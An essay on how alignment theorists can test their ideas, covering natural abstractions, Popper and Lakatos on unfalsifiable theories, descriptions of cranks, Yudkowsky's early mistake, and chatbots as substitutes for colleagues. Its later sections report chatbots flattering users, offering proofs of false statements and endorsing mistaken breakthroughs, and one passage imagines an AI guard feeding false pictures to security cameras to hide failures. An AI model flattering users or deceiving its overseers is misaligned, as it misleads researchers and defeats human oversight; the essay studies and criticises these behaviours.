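That reply does rule something out. A gear has a speed and a temperature, and in principle a mind could track any mixture of the two, such as the speed plus half the temperature. Researchers could test Wentworth's version by training many capable networks on gears. Finding a different mixture in each network would be strong evidence against it, while finding that nearly all of them tracked speed and temperature separately would support it.

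Without a specific test, it is hard to evaluate the probabilities people give. Wentworth has said he is at least 85% confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions. Nobody can score that estimate until someone specifies which minds to examine and how similar their concepts have to be.

### Natural latents and an experiment that taught little

At the end of 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had an answer to one of the main criticisms. They defined a natural latent, a summary of a system that you can recover from different parts of it. Once you know the summary, examining one part gives you no further information about the others. The summary still works when these two conditions hold only approximately. The temperature of a gas roughly qualifies, because you can measure it in any corner of the box, and once you know it, examining one corner gives you almost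 no further information about another.

This is useful because it can show that two observers have found the same thing in different words. Suppose they make the same predictions about a system with two parts. One observer has a summary A, and the parts are independent once you know A. The other has a summary B that you can work out from either part alone. Once you know A, the value of B worked out from the first part is independent of the value worked out from the second. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value, so A determines B. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other.

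This is a clear result that any mathematician can check, and it improves on the earlier theorems. But it doesn't show that most systems have natural latents or that neural networks learn them.

In early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to apply the theory by building an image editor. It would find natural latents inside an image-generating network and let users change them, for example to move one person's head. They tried the easiest method at every stage, hoping either to succeed quickly or to learn something from the failure. The editor didn't work very well, and Wentworth later called the project a pretty major mistake, mostly because it gave them so little useful feedback.

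Failing to build the editor was weak evidence against the theory, because a rushed attempt would probably have failed even if the theory were right. A smaller test of one uncertain point, such as whether the network represented natural latents at all, would have fit Chan's advice better. A few weeks spent applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) describes natural latents as a major foothold and says that he and Lorell are looking for the next one, though they don't know what it will look like. They expect to get feedback by checking their mathematics against ordinary physical systems, such as gases. They would also like to study how trained networks represent the world, but they understand that side of the problem less well. One of their open questions is how minds represent the information that natural latents pick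 out, a question Jenner and colleagues had raised in 2023. One commenter thought that Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a very general theory, and should study particular concepts in detail first.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten people work full-time in the wider area. It lists a paper by Wentworth and Lorell on natural latents, and condensation, a separate mathematical theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. It also lists the Platonic representation hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who compared neural networks and found that their internal representations tend to become more alike as the networks become more capable. Their finding is some of the best experimental support for the idea that different minds learn similar concepts. But it doesn't test Wentworth's mathematical account of those concepts, which could be wrong even if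 networks do converge.

### Does demanding tests lead to streetlighting?

Wentworth thinks alignment researchers have the opposite problem, and test too much of what is easy to test. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) opens with the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. Streetlighting in research means working on what is easy to measure or publish instead of what matters most.

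Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to report what it really knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on an easier problem and gets modest results, so funders keep paying him. After enough rounds of this, most of the field consists of people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter. Wentworth thinks researchers also flinch from the hard part of a problem as soon as they see no way to start, and find a reason to work on something easier.

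The story about Alice and Bob is invented, but it is plausible because funders can see results much more easily than importance. Wentworth says the easy problems could still be the right ones. He assumes in the essay that most researchers are streetlighting, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. His own grant is a partial counterexample, since funders gave a difficult theoretical project their top score and were willing to trust his judgement about what to work on.

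Another argument is that some dangers can't be tested before they arrive. Suppose an AI system guards a building and learns to feed false pictures to the security cameras. Its owners rely on those pictures to notice failures, so they would see no error to learn from. In an earlier essay on worlds where iterative design fails, Wentworth argued that people will probably fix the problems they can find by trial and error, so the most dangerous problems are likely to be the ones it misses, and researchers should concentrate on those.

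This is a strong argument against relying only on experiments with today's models. Researchers can build a small version of the camera problem in which they know what happened, and check whether a proposed method catches the deception. But a method that works on a weak system may fail on a stronger one. Wentworth worries about this more than about theory losing touch with practice. He gives the example of a future model that in effect simulates a society of people talking to each other. Findings about a simpler language model might still be true then, but no longer matter much.

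Even so, the argument rules out only direct tests on the dangerous system. Theorists can still prove things, look for counterexamples and ask critics to break their proposals. The argument is also no reason to delay testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is a claim about existing minds and ordinary objects such as gears. What researchers can test also changes over time. In a note added in December 2024, Chan observed that many questions that were conceptual in 2022 had since become empirical because AI models had improved so much.

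Wentworth defends theory by arguing that engineers usually succeed by trial and error only where they already have a solid theory to narrow the search. Kwa gave a counterexample from biology. In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out from theory that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but researchers needed X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA. A commenter on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* replied that biology owes a great deal to the theoretical idea that the hereditary molecule is an irregular crystal, and still can't cure cancer because it has too little theory. Kwa recommended the reply as important context. In this example, researchers learned what to look for from theory and found it by experiment, which supports doing both.

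As a remedy, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about the skill of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community mostly separate from the rest of the field, where they would be under less pressure to choose easy problems. But by December 2024 he had also given up hope that the wider field would soon agree on its problems and methods, and he expected to rely on fewer outside contributors. Jenner, Lang and Chan were outsiders to his project who knew machine learning and were willing to spend months on his theorems. A separate community would have to find such people among its own members or keep inviting them in.

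## Unfalsifiable and crank-like work

A researcher can still test an untested theory, but testing no longer helps once they have adjusted the theory after every objection until no result could count against it. Outsiders often can't tell these situations apart, and may call the researcher a crank in either case.

A theory is untested if somebody could test it today but nobody has. It is untestable for now if the test needs something that doesn't exist yet, such as a more capable AI system. It is protected from every test if the author would explain away any possible result. A crank is a person who holds to a claimed breakthrough against competent criticism and explains the criticism away.

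A crank's claim can be easy to test. For example, anyone could check a supposed perpetual motion machine by leaving it running. However, a careful, well-liked researcher can end up with an unfalsifiable theory after making a series of changes that each seemed sensible.

### Theories that fit everything

The philosopher Karl Popper became interested in this problem in Vienna in 1919. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1962) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler interpreted the case easily without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his experience of a thousand such cases, and Popper replied that he supposed it was now a thousand and one.

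Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both acts by feelings of inferiority. The first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Adler's admirers were impressed that the theory always fitted, but Popper came to see this as its weakness, because a theory that fits whatever people do gives no reason to expect one thing instead of another.

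Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice as much as older physics could account for. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed stars near the sun during the 1919 eclipse and found the shift. If the stars had appeared in their usual places, the theory would have been wrong. Popper called a theory falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation in this way, and thought that only falsifiable theories were scientific. He also thought researchers should agree beforehand which results would refute a theory, and should count a success as support only if the theory could have failed the test.

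Popper noticed that some theories included an explanation of why critics rejected them. Marxists said that people rejected Marx because of their class interest, and Freudians said that people rejected Freud because of their repressions. Popper still thought untestable ideas could have value. He said that nearly all scientific theories had grown out of myths, and that Freud and Adler had probably seen some important things. But he said they couldn't claim their daily observations as support for their theories.

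### When it is reasonable to keep a refuted theory

Astronomers who followed Popper's advice literally would have given up Newton's theory of gravity far too early. In the 1840s Uranus was off the path astronomers had calculated from the theory. They kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 an observer in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit didn't match the theory either, so astronomers looked for another unknown planet, this time close to the sun. They never found one. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a different theory of gravity.

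Astronomers had good reason to try the idea both times. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, wanted an account of science that allowed for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of one theory at a time. The theories share a hard core of claims that researchers don't intend to give up, such as Newton's laws. A protective belt of other assumptions, such as the number of planets, surrounds the core. Predictions depend on both, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the core or the belt is false, and researchers usually respond by changing the belt.

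Lakatos called a programme progressive if changes to it lead to surprising new predictions and some of these come true. For example, astronomers who proposed a planet beyond Uranus could work out where to point a telescope to look for it. A programme is degenerating if the changes produce no new predictions, or only ones that fail. Lakatos's main example was Marxism, whose followers explained afterwards why the first socialist revolution had happened in backward Russia instead of an industrial country.

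Lakatos had earlier studied how mathematicians redefine terms to protect conjectures from counterexamples. Mathematicians once conjectured that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Somebody could save the conjecture by saying that only solids that give 2 are proper solids, but that would make it true by definition.

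A better redefinition came from asking why the exceptions occur. If the surface is in one piece and no face has a hole, the answer is 2 minus twice the number of tunnels through the solid. A picture frame has one tunnel and gives 0. With this rule you can predict, before counting anything, that a solid with two tunnels gives −2. So changing a definition after a counterexample can be good work if the new definition lets people work out something they didn't already know.

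### Laudan's objection

Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that philosophers had never found a criterion that separates science from everything else, and probably never would. By Popper's criterion, flat-earthers are scientific as long as they can name some observation that would change their minds. Most beliefs that people dismiss as cranky are testable, and many have already failed their tests. Laudan pointed out that whether a theory can be tested has no bearing on whether to believe it.

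Other criteria are too strict. One possible rule counts only well-tested claims as scientific. Laudan asked whether a scientist who discusses a new conjecture before anyone knows how to test it well has stopped doing science. If so, much of alignment theory would not count as science either. Laudan also complained that philosophers had used these criteria mainly to discredit their opponents. He suggested dropping words like "pseudoscience" and asking what evidence supports a claim.

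Not everyone accepted this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes renewed interest in the question, including attempts to answer it with virtue epistemology, which looks at people's intellectual habits and character as well as their claims. That approach is closer to the definition of a crank used here, which is based on how someone handles objections.

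You can judge one person's work without settling what science is. Popper's most useful advice is to write down what would count against a theory before looking at the evidence. A reader can follow Lakatos by going through someone's papers in order and checking whether the revisions led to anything new that turned out to be right. Laudan's question about evidence applies to any claim, whoever makes it.

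Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and set no deadline, so a researcher can always say that the recovery is coming. An individual may also have published only three or four papers, which gives readers little to judge. But readers can still conclude that a theory is doing badly at the moment, which is usually enough reason not to build on it.

### Four replies to a failed prediction

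Suppose a researcher thinks AI models deceive people because they have absorbed conflicting values from millions of authors. The researcher calls a model *unified* if it learned its values from one consistent rulebook, and predicts that unified models will rarely hide their mistakes. A colleague trains 20 small models on a rulebook and 20 on a mixture of texts, gives every model programming tasks that it is bound to get partly wrong, and checks whether it admits its mistakes. The unified models hide a mistake in 31% of the runs and the others in 30%.

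The researcher first blames the experiment, suggesting that the models never properly learned the rulebook. This objection is reasonable, and the colleague can check it by quizzing the models. If the models get 95% of the questions right and the researcher still says they didn't learn the rulebook, the objection is no longer reasonable.

Next, the researcher redefines a unified model as one that has made the rules its own, not just learned them. This could be an improvement if the researcher can identify unified models without first checking whether they hide mistakes. For example, unified models might be those that give the same answer to a moral question however it is worded. The colleague could sort the 40 models by that measure and compare them again. But if the researcher decides that any model that hides a mistake can't have been unified, the claim that unified models don't hide mistakes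 becomes true by definition. The redefinition is then a protective move, a change whose only effect is to save the theory.

The researcher then says that small models are too simple to have values, and that the theory is about more capable systems. That may well be true, but to keep the theory testable, the researcher needs to say roughly how capable a model must be and what results to expect from models below that threshold. Perhaps the gap between unified models and others should widen as models grow. Deferring the test to future systems stops being reasonable when a model passes the stated threshold, the prediction fails again, and the researcher raises the threshold.

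By now several people have criticised the theory, and the researcher replies that they don't understand it. That may be true, since a new framework is easy to misread. A critic can check by restating the theory until the researcher accepts the restatement, then repeating the objection. If the objection still applies, the researcher has to answer it. It is unreasonable to claim that a critic has misunderstood if the only evidence is that the critic disagrees.

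| Reply | Reasonable while | Protective once |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment was faulty | Somebody can check for the fault | A check finds no fault and the reply stays the same |
| The term means something else | People can apply the new meaning before they see the result | The result decides whether the term applies |
| The theory is about future systems | The researcher says which systems, and what to expect on the way | The threshold rises whenever a model reaches it |
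| The critics don't understand | The researcher can show what they misread | Disagreement is the only sign of misunderstanding |

Researchers have trouble noticing this slide in their own work because people usually judge each excuse separately. Suppose a theory starts with a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, it will fail every test, and if it is true, it will fail a test only when some excuse holds, which has a 30% chance of happening. After one failure, the theory's chance of being true falls to about 23%. After three failures with three independent excuses, it is under 3%. A researcher who looks only at the latest excuse may fairly say that it has a 30% chance of being right, but forget that the theory now needs all three to be right.

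The label "crank" fits only researchers who still claim a breakthrough and keep explaining away competent criticism. Making one of these moves isn't enough, since most researchers have probably blamed an experiment that was fine.

### Five descriptions of cranks

The science writer Martin Gardner wrote the classic description of cranks in *In the Name of Science* (1952), a book about flat-earthers, dowsers, medical cults and similar movements. He thought a crank's most important trait was working in almost total isolation from colleagues, by which he meant a lack of useful exchange rather than geographic distance. He also described cranks' paranoid tendencies. They think they are geniuses, regard other researchers as ignorant, believe that people are persecuting them, attack the most famous scientists and best-established theories, and often write in jargon full of terms they have coined.

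Gardner based this on case histories of people he chose because he already considered their ideas discredited. So he could say what those people had in common, but not how many sound researchers have the same traits. Isolation and coined terms are also common among people starting a new field.

The mathematician Underwood Dudley collected letters and pamphlets from amateurs for *Mathematical Cranks* (1992) and for earlier work on people who try to trisect angles, which means dividing any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method can do this. Those tools can produce only lengths that can be calculated from whole numbers using arithmetic and repeated square roots. Trisecting a 60° angle would require a length x for which 8x³ − 6x = 1, and no such calculation gives one.

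Dudley found that the trisectors were mostly older men, often retired, who knew little mathematics beyond school geometry. Many thought "impossible" meant that nobody had succeeded yet. Some of their constructions were very good approximations, and he suggested telling the trisectors how large the error was. Dudley's evidence is better than Gardner's in one respect, because a proof shows that all the trisectors were wrong. But he mostly heard from people persistent enough to write to mathematicians.

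The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote his crackpot index partly as a joke, drawing on years of reading physics discussions online. A theory starts with −5 points. It gets 1 point for each statement that is widely agreed to be false, 5 for each word in capital letters, 10 for each new term without a proper definition, and 40 if its author compares himself to Galileo. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming to have a revolutionary theory but giving no concrete testable predictions. Baez didn't derive the scores from data.

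Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008) to decide quickly which of the many papers he saw were worth reading. Some signs are mathematical, such as an approach that conflicts with a known impossibility result the paper never mentions, or one that seems to prove something much stronger that is probably false. Others are about presentation, such as not using TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians prefer. Aaronson joked that this sign already catches most wrong papers, but named two pioneers of quantum computing, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, as exceptions.

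In *What I learned as a hired consultant to autodidact physicists* (2016), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder describes charging amateurs to talk with her about their theories. Many were retired or nearly so, and had worked in engineering. They had usually learned physics from popular articles and took the metaphors and illustrations literally, because they didn't know the mathematics behind them. Hossenfelder stopped thinking of them as crackpots. They could learn what they didn't know, and by paying a physicist to discuss their ideas they were at least looking for an outside check. She also wrote that physicists can recognise an outsider after a few sentences, though that is a judgement more about the person's training than about whether the idea is right.

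| Sign | Who mentions it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The result contradicts a known proof | Dudley, Aaronson | The argument |
| The author repeats a false statement after careful correction | Baez | The argument, and how the author handles objections |
| A revolutionary theory makes no testable predictions | Baez | The argument |
| New terms have no proper definition | Baez | The argument |
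| The author coins a lot of terms | Gardner | Style, if the definitions are clear |
| The author has no useful contact with colleagues | Gardner | Missing checks, which make mistakes likelier |
| The paper cites no earlier work | Aaronson | Missing checks, and perhaps rediscovery |
| Capital letters, or the wrong typesetting | Baez, Aaronson | Style |
| The author is a retired engineer | Dudley, Hossenfelder | Status |

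An author's style and status may help a busy person decide what to read, but they can't show where an argument goes wrong. Judging an idea by who holds similar ones can mislead even excellent scientists. Galileo rejected the correct theory that the moon causes the tides, and Popper thinks he did so because astrologers believed that the heavens influence the earth.

### Yudkowsky's account of a six-year mistake

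Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, published a series of essays in September 2008 about a mistake he had made. In 1997, aged about 18, he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and believed he had an argument that this was right whatever the facts turned out to be.

Yudkowsky (2008) sets out the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other. That possibility doesn't affect what anyone should do, so we can act as if life has a meaning. People have failed to agree on what it is, so we need a superintelligence to find out. If the superintelligence kills everyone, either that was the right thing to do, or nothing is right or wrong and there was no reason to object.

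On this argument, even human extinction would not have shown that the plan was bad. The step about a meaningless life is sound, since a case in which all outcomes are equally good can't affect the choice between them. The mistake was in the case where life does have meaning. There, Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would be compelled to do it, but a superintelligence could know what people mean by "right" and do something else.

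He describes several reasons the mistake persisted. He excused himself from defining "intelligence" or "meaning" because earlier thinkers' definitions had missed the point. He was good at refuting other people's arguments but didn't hold his own to the same standard. When faced with the objection that nobody can derive what ought to happen from pure logic, he answered that this resembled the puzzle of why anything exists at all, so the problem must be beyond human understanding. He also thought the work was too urgent to stop for better concepts, because somebody might develop nanotechnology weapons first.

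Around 2001, Yudkowsky began to take seriously the idea that an AI might need a special design to be safe, but he treated this as a precaution in case his main view was wrong. He could therefore raise his estimate of the chance that he was mistaken a little at a time without ever reconsidering the plan. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he adds that people in the field lost status by admitting that they weren't ready to write code, and that he had absorbed the same attitude. He also hadn't really believed that a disaster was possible.

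Critics didn't always help. When Yudkowsky published a draft chapter in 2002, a reader, Emil Gilliam, suggested that his picture of AI was too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that people probably couldn't build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand it well enough. He now calls this an excuse. In a 2004 mailing list message, he also observed that the more he argued against a particular question, the more his attention shifted to it, even if it was the wrong question.

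According to *[SEQ RERUN] That Tiny Note of Discord*, a later summary of one of his essays, Yudkowsky began to move away from his earlier views when he noticed a tiny inconsistency. He dates the real break to late 2002, and *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) attributes it to a science fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without any thinking. Until then he had contrasted human intelligence with natural selection, and the story gave him a third example. He saw that all three steer the future towards some outcomes and away from others, and that such a process can steer towards anything. He then asked what his 1997 design would really have done, as far as it was clear enough to do anything, and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools with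 no purpose to use them for.

Yudkowsky's explanation of the mistake may be tidier than what happened. He is recalling events from at least six years earlier, and he warns that he isn't sure of their order, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he can't bear to reread his old writing. By 2008 he had also become a strong advocate of careful reasoning, and he tells the story partly to teach it.

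The account complicates the case for outside checks. Yudkowsky had critics, at least one of whom had a good point, but he could answer them all to his own satisfaction. He seems to have recognized his mistake through his own thinking. Still, the new idea helped because it gave him a definite question about his old design that could have a bad answer. He might have asked it years earlier if somebody he respected had insisted that he describe, step by step, what the system would do.

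One reader of the 2008 essays asked him how much these failures had reduced his confidence in his current thinking. Another complained that nobody ever tested his new position either. Admitting an old mistake is good evidence that someone can change their mind, but it doesn't show that their new view is right.

### Hard cases

Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher and radio engineer with no university post, published a solution in 1952 to a problem that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. This is no longer true if you add the square root of −5 to the whole numbers, because 6 is then both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Heegner set out to prove that exactly nine extensions by the square root of a negative number keep the property. Experts thought his proof had a serious gap and mostly ignored it. Alan Baker and Harold Stark each solved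 the problem in the 1960s, and Stark then showed, after Heegner's death in 1965, that the gap was minor.

Heegner lacked standing in the field and experts rejected his breakthrough, but he wasn't a crank, because he had published his argument in a journal where any number theorist could check it. The definition used here depends on how people treat objections, so somebody who answers every critic with insults is a crank even if their theory is correct. Laudan similarly calls willingness to change one's mind commendable but no guide to whether a belief is well founded, so critics still have to look at the argument.

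Even highly accomplished scientists can keep revising a theory to protect it from contrary evidence. The chemist Linus Pauling had won two Nobel prizes when Dan Shechtman reported a metal alloy whose atoms were arranged with a symmetry that crystals were not supposed to have. In 1985 Pauling suggested that the sample was many ordinary crystals grown together at angles. This was a reasonable, testable idea, but microscopists looked for the joined crystals and didn't find them. Pauling proposed new versions of his explanation for later data, and still hadn't accepted the discovery when he died in 1994. Shechtman won a Nobel prize for it in 2011.

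A well-known researcher who stops answering critics is harder to judge. They may be ill, busy, or tired of an objection they have already answered repeatedly, so silence alone does not count as explaining criticism away. But if they keep publishing work that depends on the disputed claim and never mention the dispute, readers should treat the objection as unanswered, just as they would for an unknown author.

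A theory about something that doesn't exist yet can be right even if nobody can test it now. An alignment theorist who says that today's models can't test a theory about superintelligence may sound like the inventor of unified models, but astronomers who believed Copernicus once had to say something similar. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Nobody saw this shift, and the Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away. Astronomers first measured it in 1838. For one of the nearest stars, it was about a third of an arcsecond, nearly 200 times smaller than the best observers could detect in the century after Copernicus published his theory.

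The Copernicans' excuse was reasonable because it committed them to saying that the stars were enormously distant and that better instruments would eventually find the shift. Their theory also made predictions that people could check sooner. For example, it predicted that Venus would show a full set of phases like the moon's, which Galileo saw through a telescope in 1610.

An alignment theorist can do the same by predicting what will change as models become more capable, or by proving something about simple systems that would also have to hold for advanced ones. A theorist can also work out what a design would do if somebody built it, which is how Yudkowsky found the flaw in his plan for a superintelligence. If a theory allows none of these checks yet, it may still be worth working on, but its author has little reason to be confident in it.

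## Chatbots in place of colleagues

An independent researcher without colleagues can show a draft to a chatbot at any hour and quickly get a detailed reply. Busy people often decline to learn a researcher's private framework, but a chatbot will discuss it for as long as the researcher likes. The replies can be useful, and they read like those of a well-informed colleague. But chatbots often go along with bad ideas, so talking to one is not a reliable outside check.

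### Why chatbots go along with bad ideas

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Models trained this way often agree with their users or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy.

A chatbot can also make a vague idea look rigorous. Suppose a researcher has a hunch that AI systems become safer as their goals come to "resonate" with people's goals, and asks a chatbot to make this precise. The chatbot might turn each set of goals into a list of numbers, define the resonance R as how closely the lists match on a scale from 0 to 1, and propose that R grows according to dR/dt = kR(1 − R), where k is a positive constant. This equation is normally used for things that spread and then level off, such as rumours. R approaches 1 from any starting value above 0, so the researcher can "derive" that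 every AI system with a little resonance ends up fully aligned. The mathematics is correct, but nobody has measured anything in an AI system that follows this equation, and a human mathematician would probably have asked where the equation came from.

Long conversations make this worse. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far. By the fortieth message, the conversation contains the researcher's definitions and many replies that treated them as sound, so another reply that accepts them fits better than one that retracts the earlier replies. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the assumptions carry over into new ones. It then resembles the like-minded critic described earlier, who misses mistakes that come from shared assumptions.

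Models also seem unlikely to suggest that there is nothing to find. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that an expected effect doesn't exist) without being told to, while human scientists propose them more readily.

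### Proofs of false statements

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) asked models to prove false statements, made by altering problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A simple false statement of this kind is that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, which holds from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the value is 41 × 41. A sycophantic answer offers a proof instead of pointing out the error. Across 504 problems, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 29% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave them 70% of the time. Instructing DeepSeek-V3.1 to check a statement before proving it made its sycophantic answers about a third less common.

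Newer models are much better at mathematics and may well do better on this test. The effect of the instructions is still relevant, because a researcher who asks for help proving a claim implies that it is true. It is safer to ask whether the claim is true and what the simplest counterexample might be. Competition problems also have definite answers, and a model that accepts a false statement about prime numbers is probably even more likely to accept a doubtful definition of "resonance", which is harder to check.

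Sycophancy is also hard to train away. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce it in a small open model. The tests included whether the model would give up a correct answer to match the user's stated belief. In comparison runs, the agents closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Each method had only about 30 minutes of training on one chip, so a company with more resources could probably do better.

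### Mistaken breakthroughs

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) describes a growing number of people who wrongly believed they had made a major discovery with a chatbot's help. It was posted on LessWrong, a discussion site closely linked to the Alignment Forum, as a companion to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), which is about people who come to believe that a chatbot has become conscious while talking to them. In both cases, the person's main evidence is what the chatbot says.

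In a typical case, the chatbot has helped with the code or mathematics and confirmed that the theory is a breakthrough, either after more than eight exchanges or with its memory of earlier conversations switched on. The author has never published peer-reviewed work in the area, and the theory combines several fields, mixing new terms with words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence". The chatbot may also have told the author that their doubts are evidence for the idea. Popper criticised theories that could be used to explain away criticism in a similar way.

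The post recommends starting with the easiest check. The researcher gives a written summary of the idea and its evidence to a leading model that has never discussed it, ideally from a new account, and decides how much weight to give the verdict before reading it. The researcher doesn't mention whose work it is, because models often validate work that users present as their own. The researcher asks whether the project is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether this looks like real research or like somebody fooling themselves, and also tells the model to consider several explanations and give each a probability.

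Next, the author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis in a sentence or two and designs an experiment that would disprove it if it were false. The author publicly registers the predicted result and the planned analysis, then runs the experiment. The prediction should be one that rival theories don't make. If the experiment costs too much, the author narrows the hypothesis until they can afford to test it. They write the shortest, clearest version they can only after this, link to the model's evaluation and the data, and politely ask other people for feedback.

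When the new model criticises the idea, the researcher will be tempted to show the criticism to the original chatbot. eggsyntax warns against this, because a chatbot that has already misled them will probably persuade them that the criticism is wrong. The new model can start to mislead them too, if they argue with it long enough to make their hopes obvious.

A chatbot's approval is, by itself, weak evidence that a theory is right. Suppose 1 in 100 claimed breakthroughs is real, and a chatbot in a new conversation approves 90% of the real ones and 20% of the others. Its approval then raises the chance that a claimed breakthrough is real from 1% to about 4%. An author who keeps opening new conversations until one goes well learns even less, because a mistaken theory has a 67% chance of being approved at least once in five independent attempts. Criticism is more useful because it usually points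 to a problem that the author can look into.

One commenter thought the experimental step demanded too much, because scientists can do useful work by collecting observations or building equipment without a hypothesis, or by explaining existing results without an experiment. The commenter would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the field and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but suspected that if the post listed exceptions, readers with a mistaken theory would assume the exceptions applied to them.

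At least one reader did make an exception of their own project. They found the post in 2025 while immersed in work that matched its list of signs, and felt crushed and humiliated. They had already wondered whether the chatbot's responses were misleading. But their theory was in the style of early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, and they believed the chatbot had only organised their reasoning. They half-convinced themselves that the warning didn't apply and carried on, now with a constant sense of dread. The experts they wrote to never replied, and they wouldn't publish the ideas in case the ideas were good. Eventually they decided to write a paper for peer review, because referees would have to evaluate it seriously.

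Going to referees was a good decision because critics who hadn't helped write the theory would examine it. The theory may also be sound. The reader pointed out that Darwin explained many existing observations before anyone could test his whole theory well. The reader also thought that warnings like this one would discourage some people with sensible ideas.

### When models make real discoveries

A chatbot's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea, as eggsyntax also says. Models have made major discoveries. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the announcement of a Lean proof made with Anthropic's Claude. A researcher might reasonably conclude that a system this capable should be able to recognise a good theory of alignment.

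But Lean checks every line of the proof, so mathematicians don't have to rely on Claude's opinion of it. Conversations about alignment theory usually have no such check. Models that do brilliant mathematics can also fall short at other research. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

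Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. An independent researcher has to choose the question first, and has nobody to tell them if it is the wrong one.

### Can models judge alignment proposals?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this kind of judgement. They used a model to write 135 proposals for experimental safety research and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The model being tested has to predict which proposal a researcher preferred in each of 92 pairs. In every pair, that researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal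 at least two points above the other.

Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of them, and nearly all the others did about as well as guessing. With 19 models tested, one could have reached 60% partly by luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more computation, which suggests it had some skill.

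Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score was uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. But the results give a researcher little reason to assume that a more capable chatbot judges proposals better.

Baig and colleagues found two causes of the models' mistakes. Swapping the order of the proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although their instructions warned against this. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, though that is a small sample. A chatbot with this bias could easily praise a theory for answering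 its author's question even when the question is a poor one.

Human experts aren't a very solid standard for this task. Before discussion, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and discussion clearly helped only when they also felt strongly confident. The 77% therefore applies to cases where one proposal seemed clearly better. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a reader objected that the models couldn't discuss their answers with anyone. The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody ran the proposed studies to see which ones worked. All the proposals were for experiments, so neither the experts nor the models had to judge a purely theoretical agenda.

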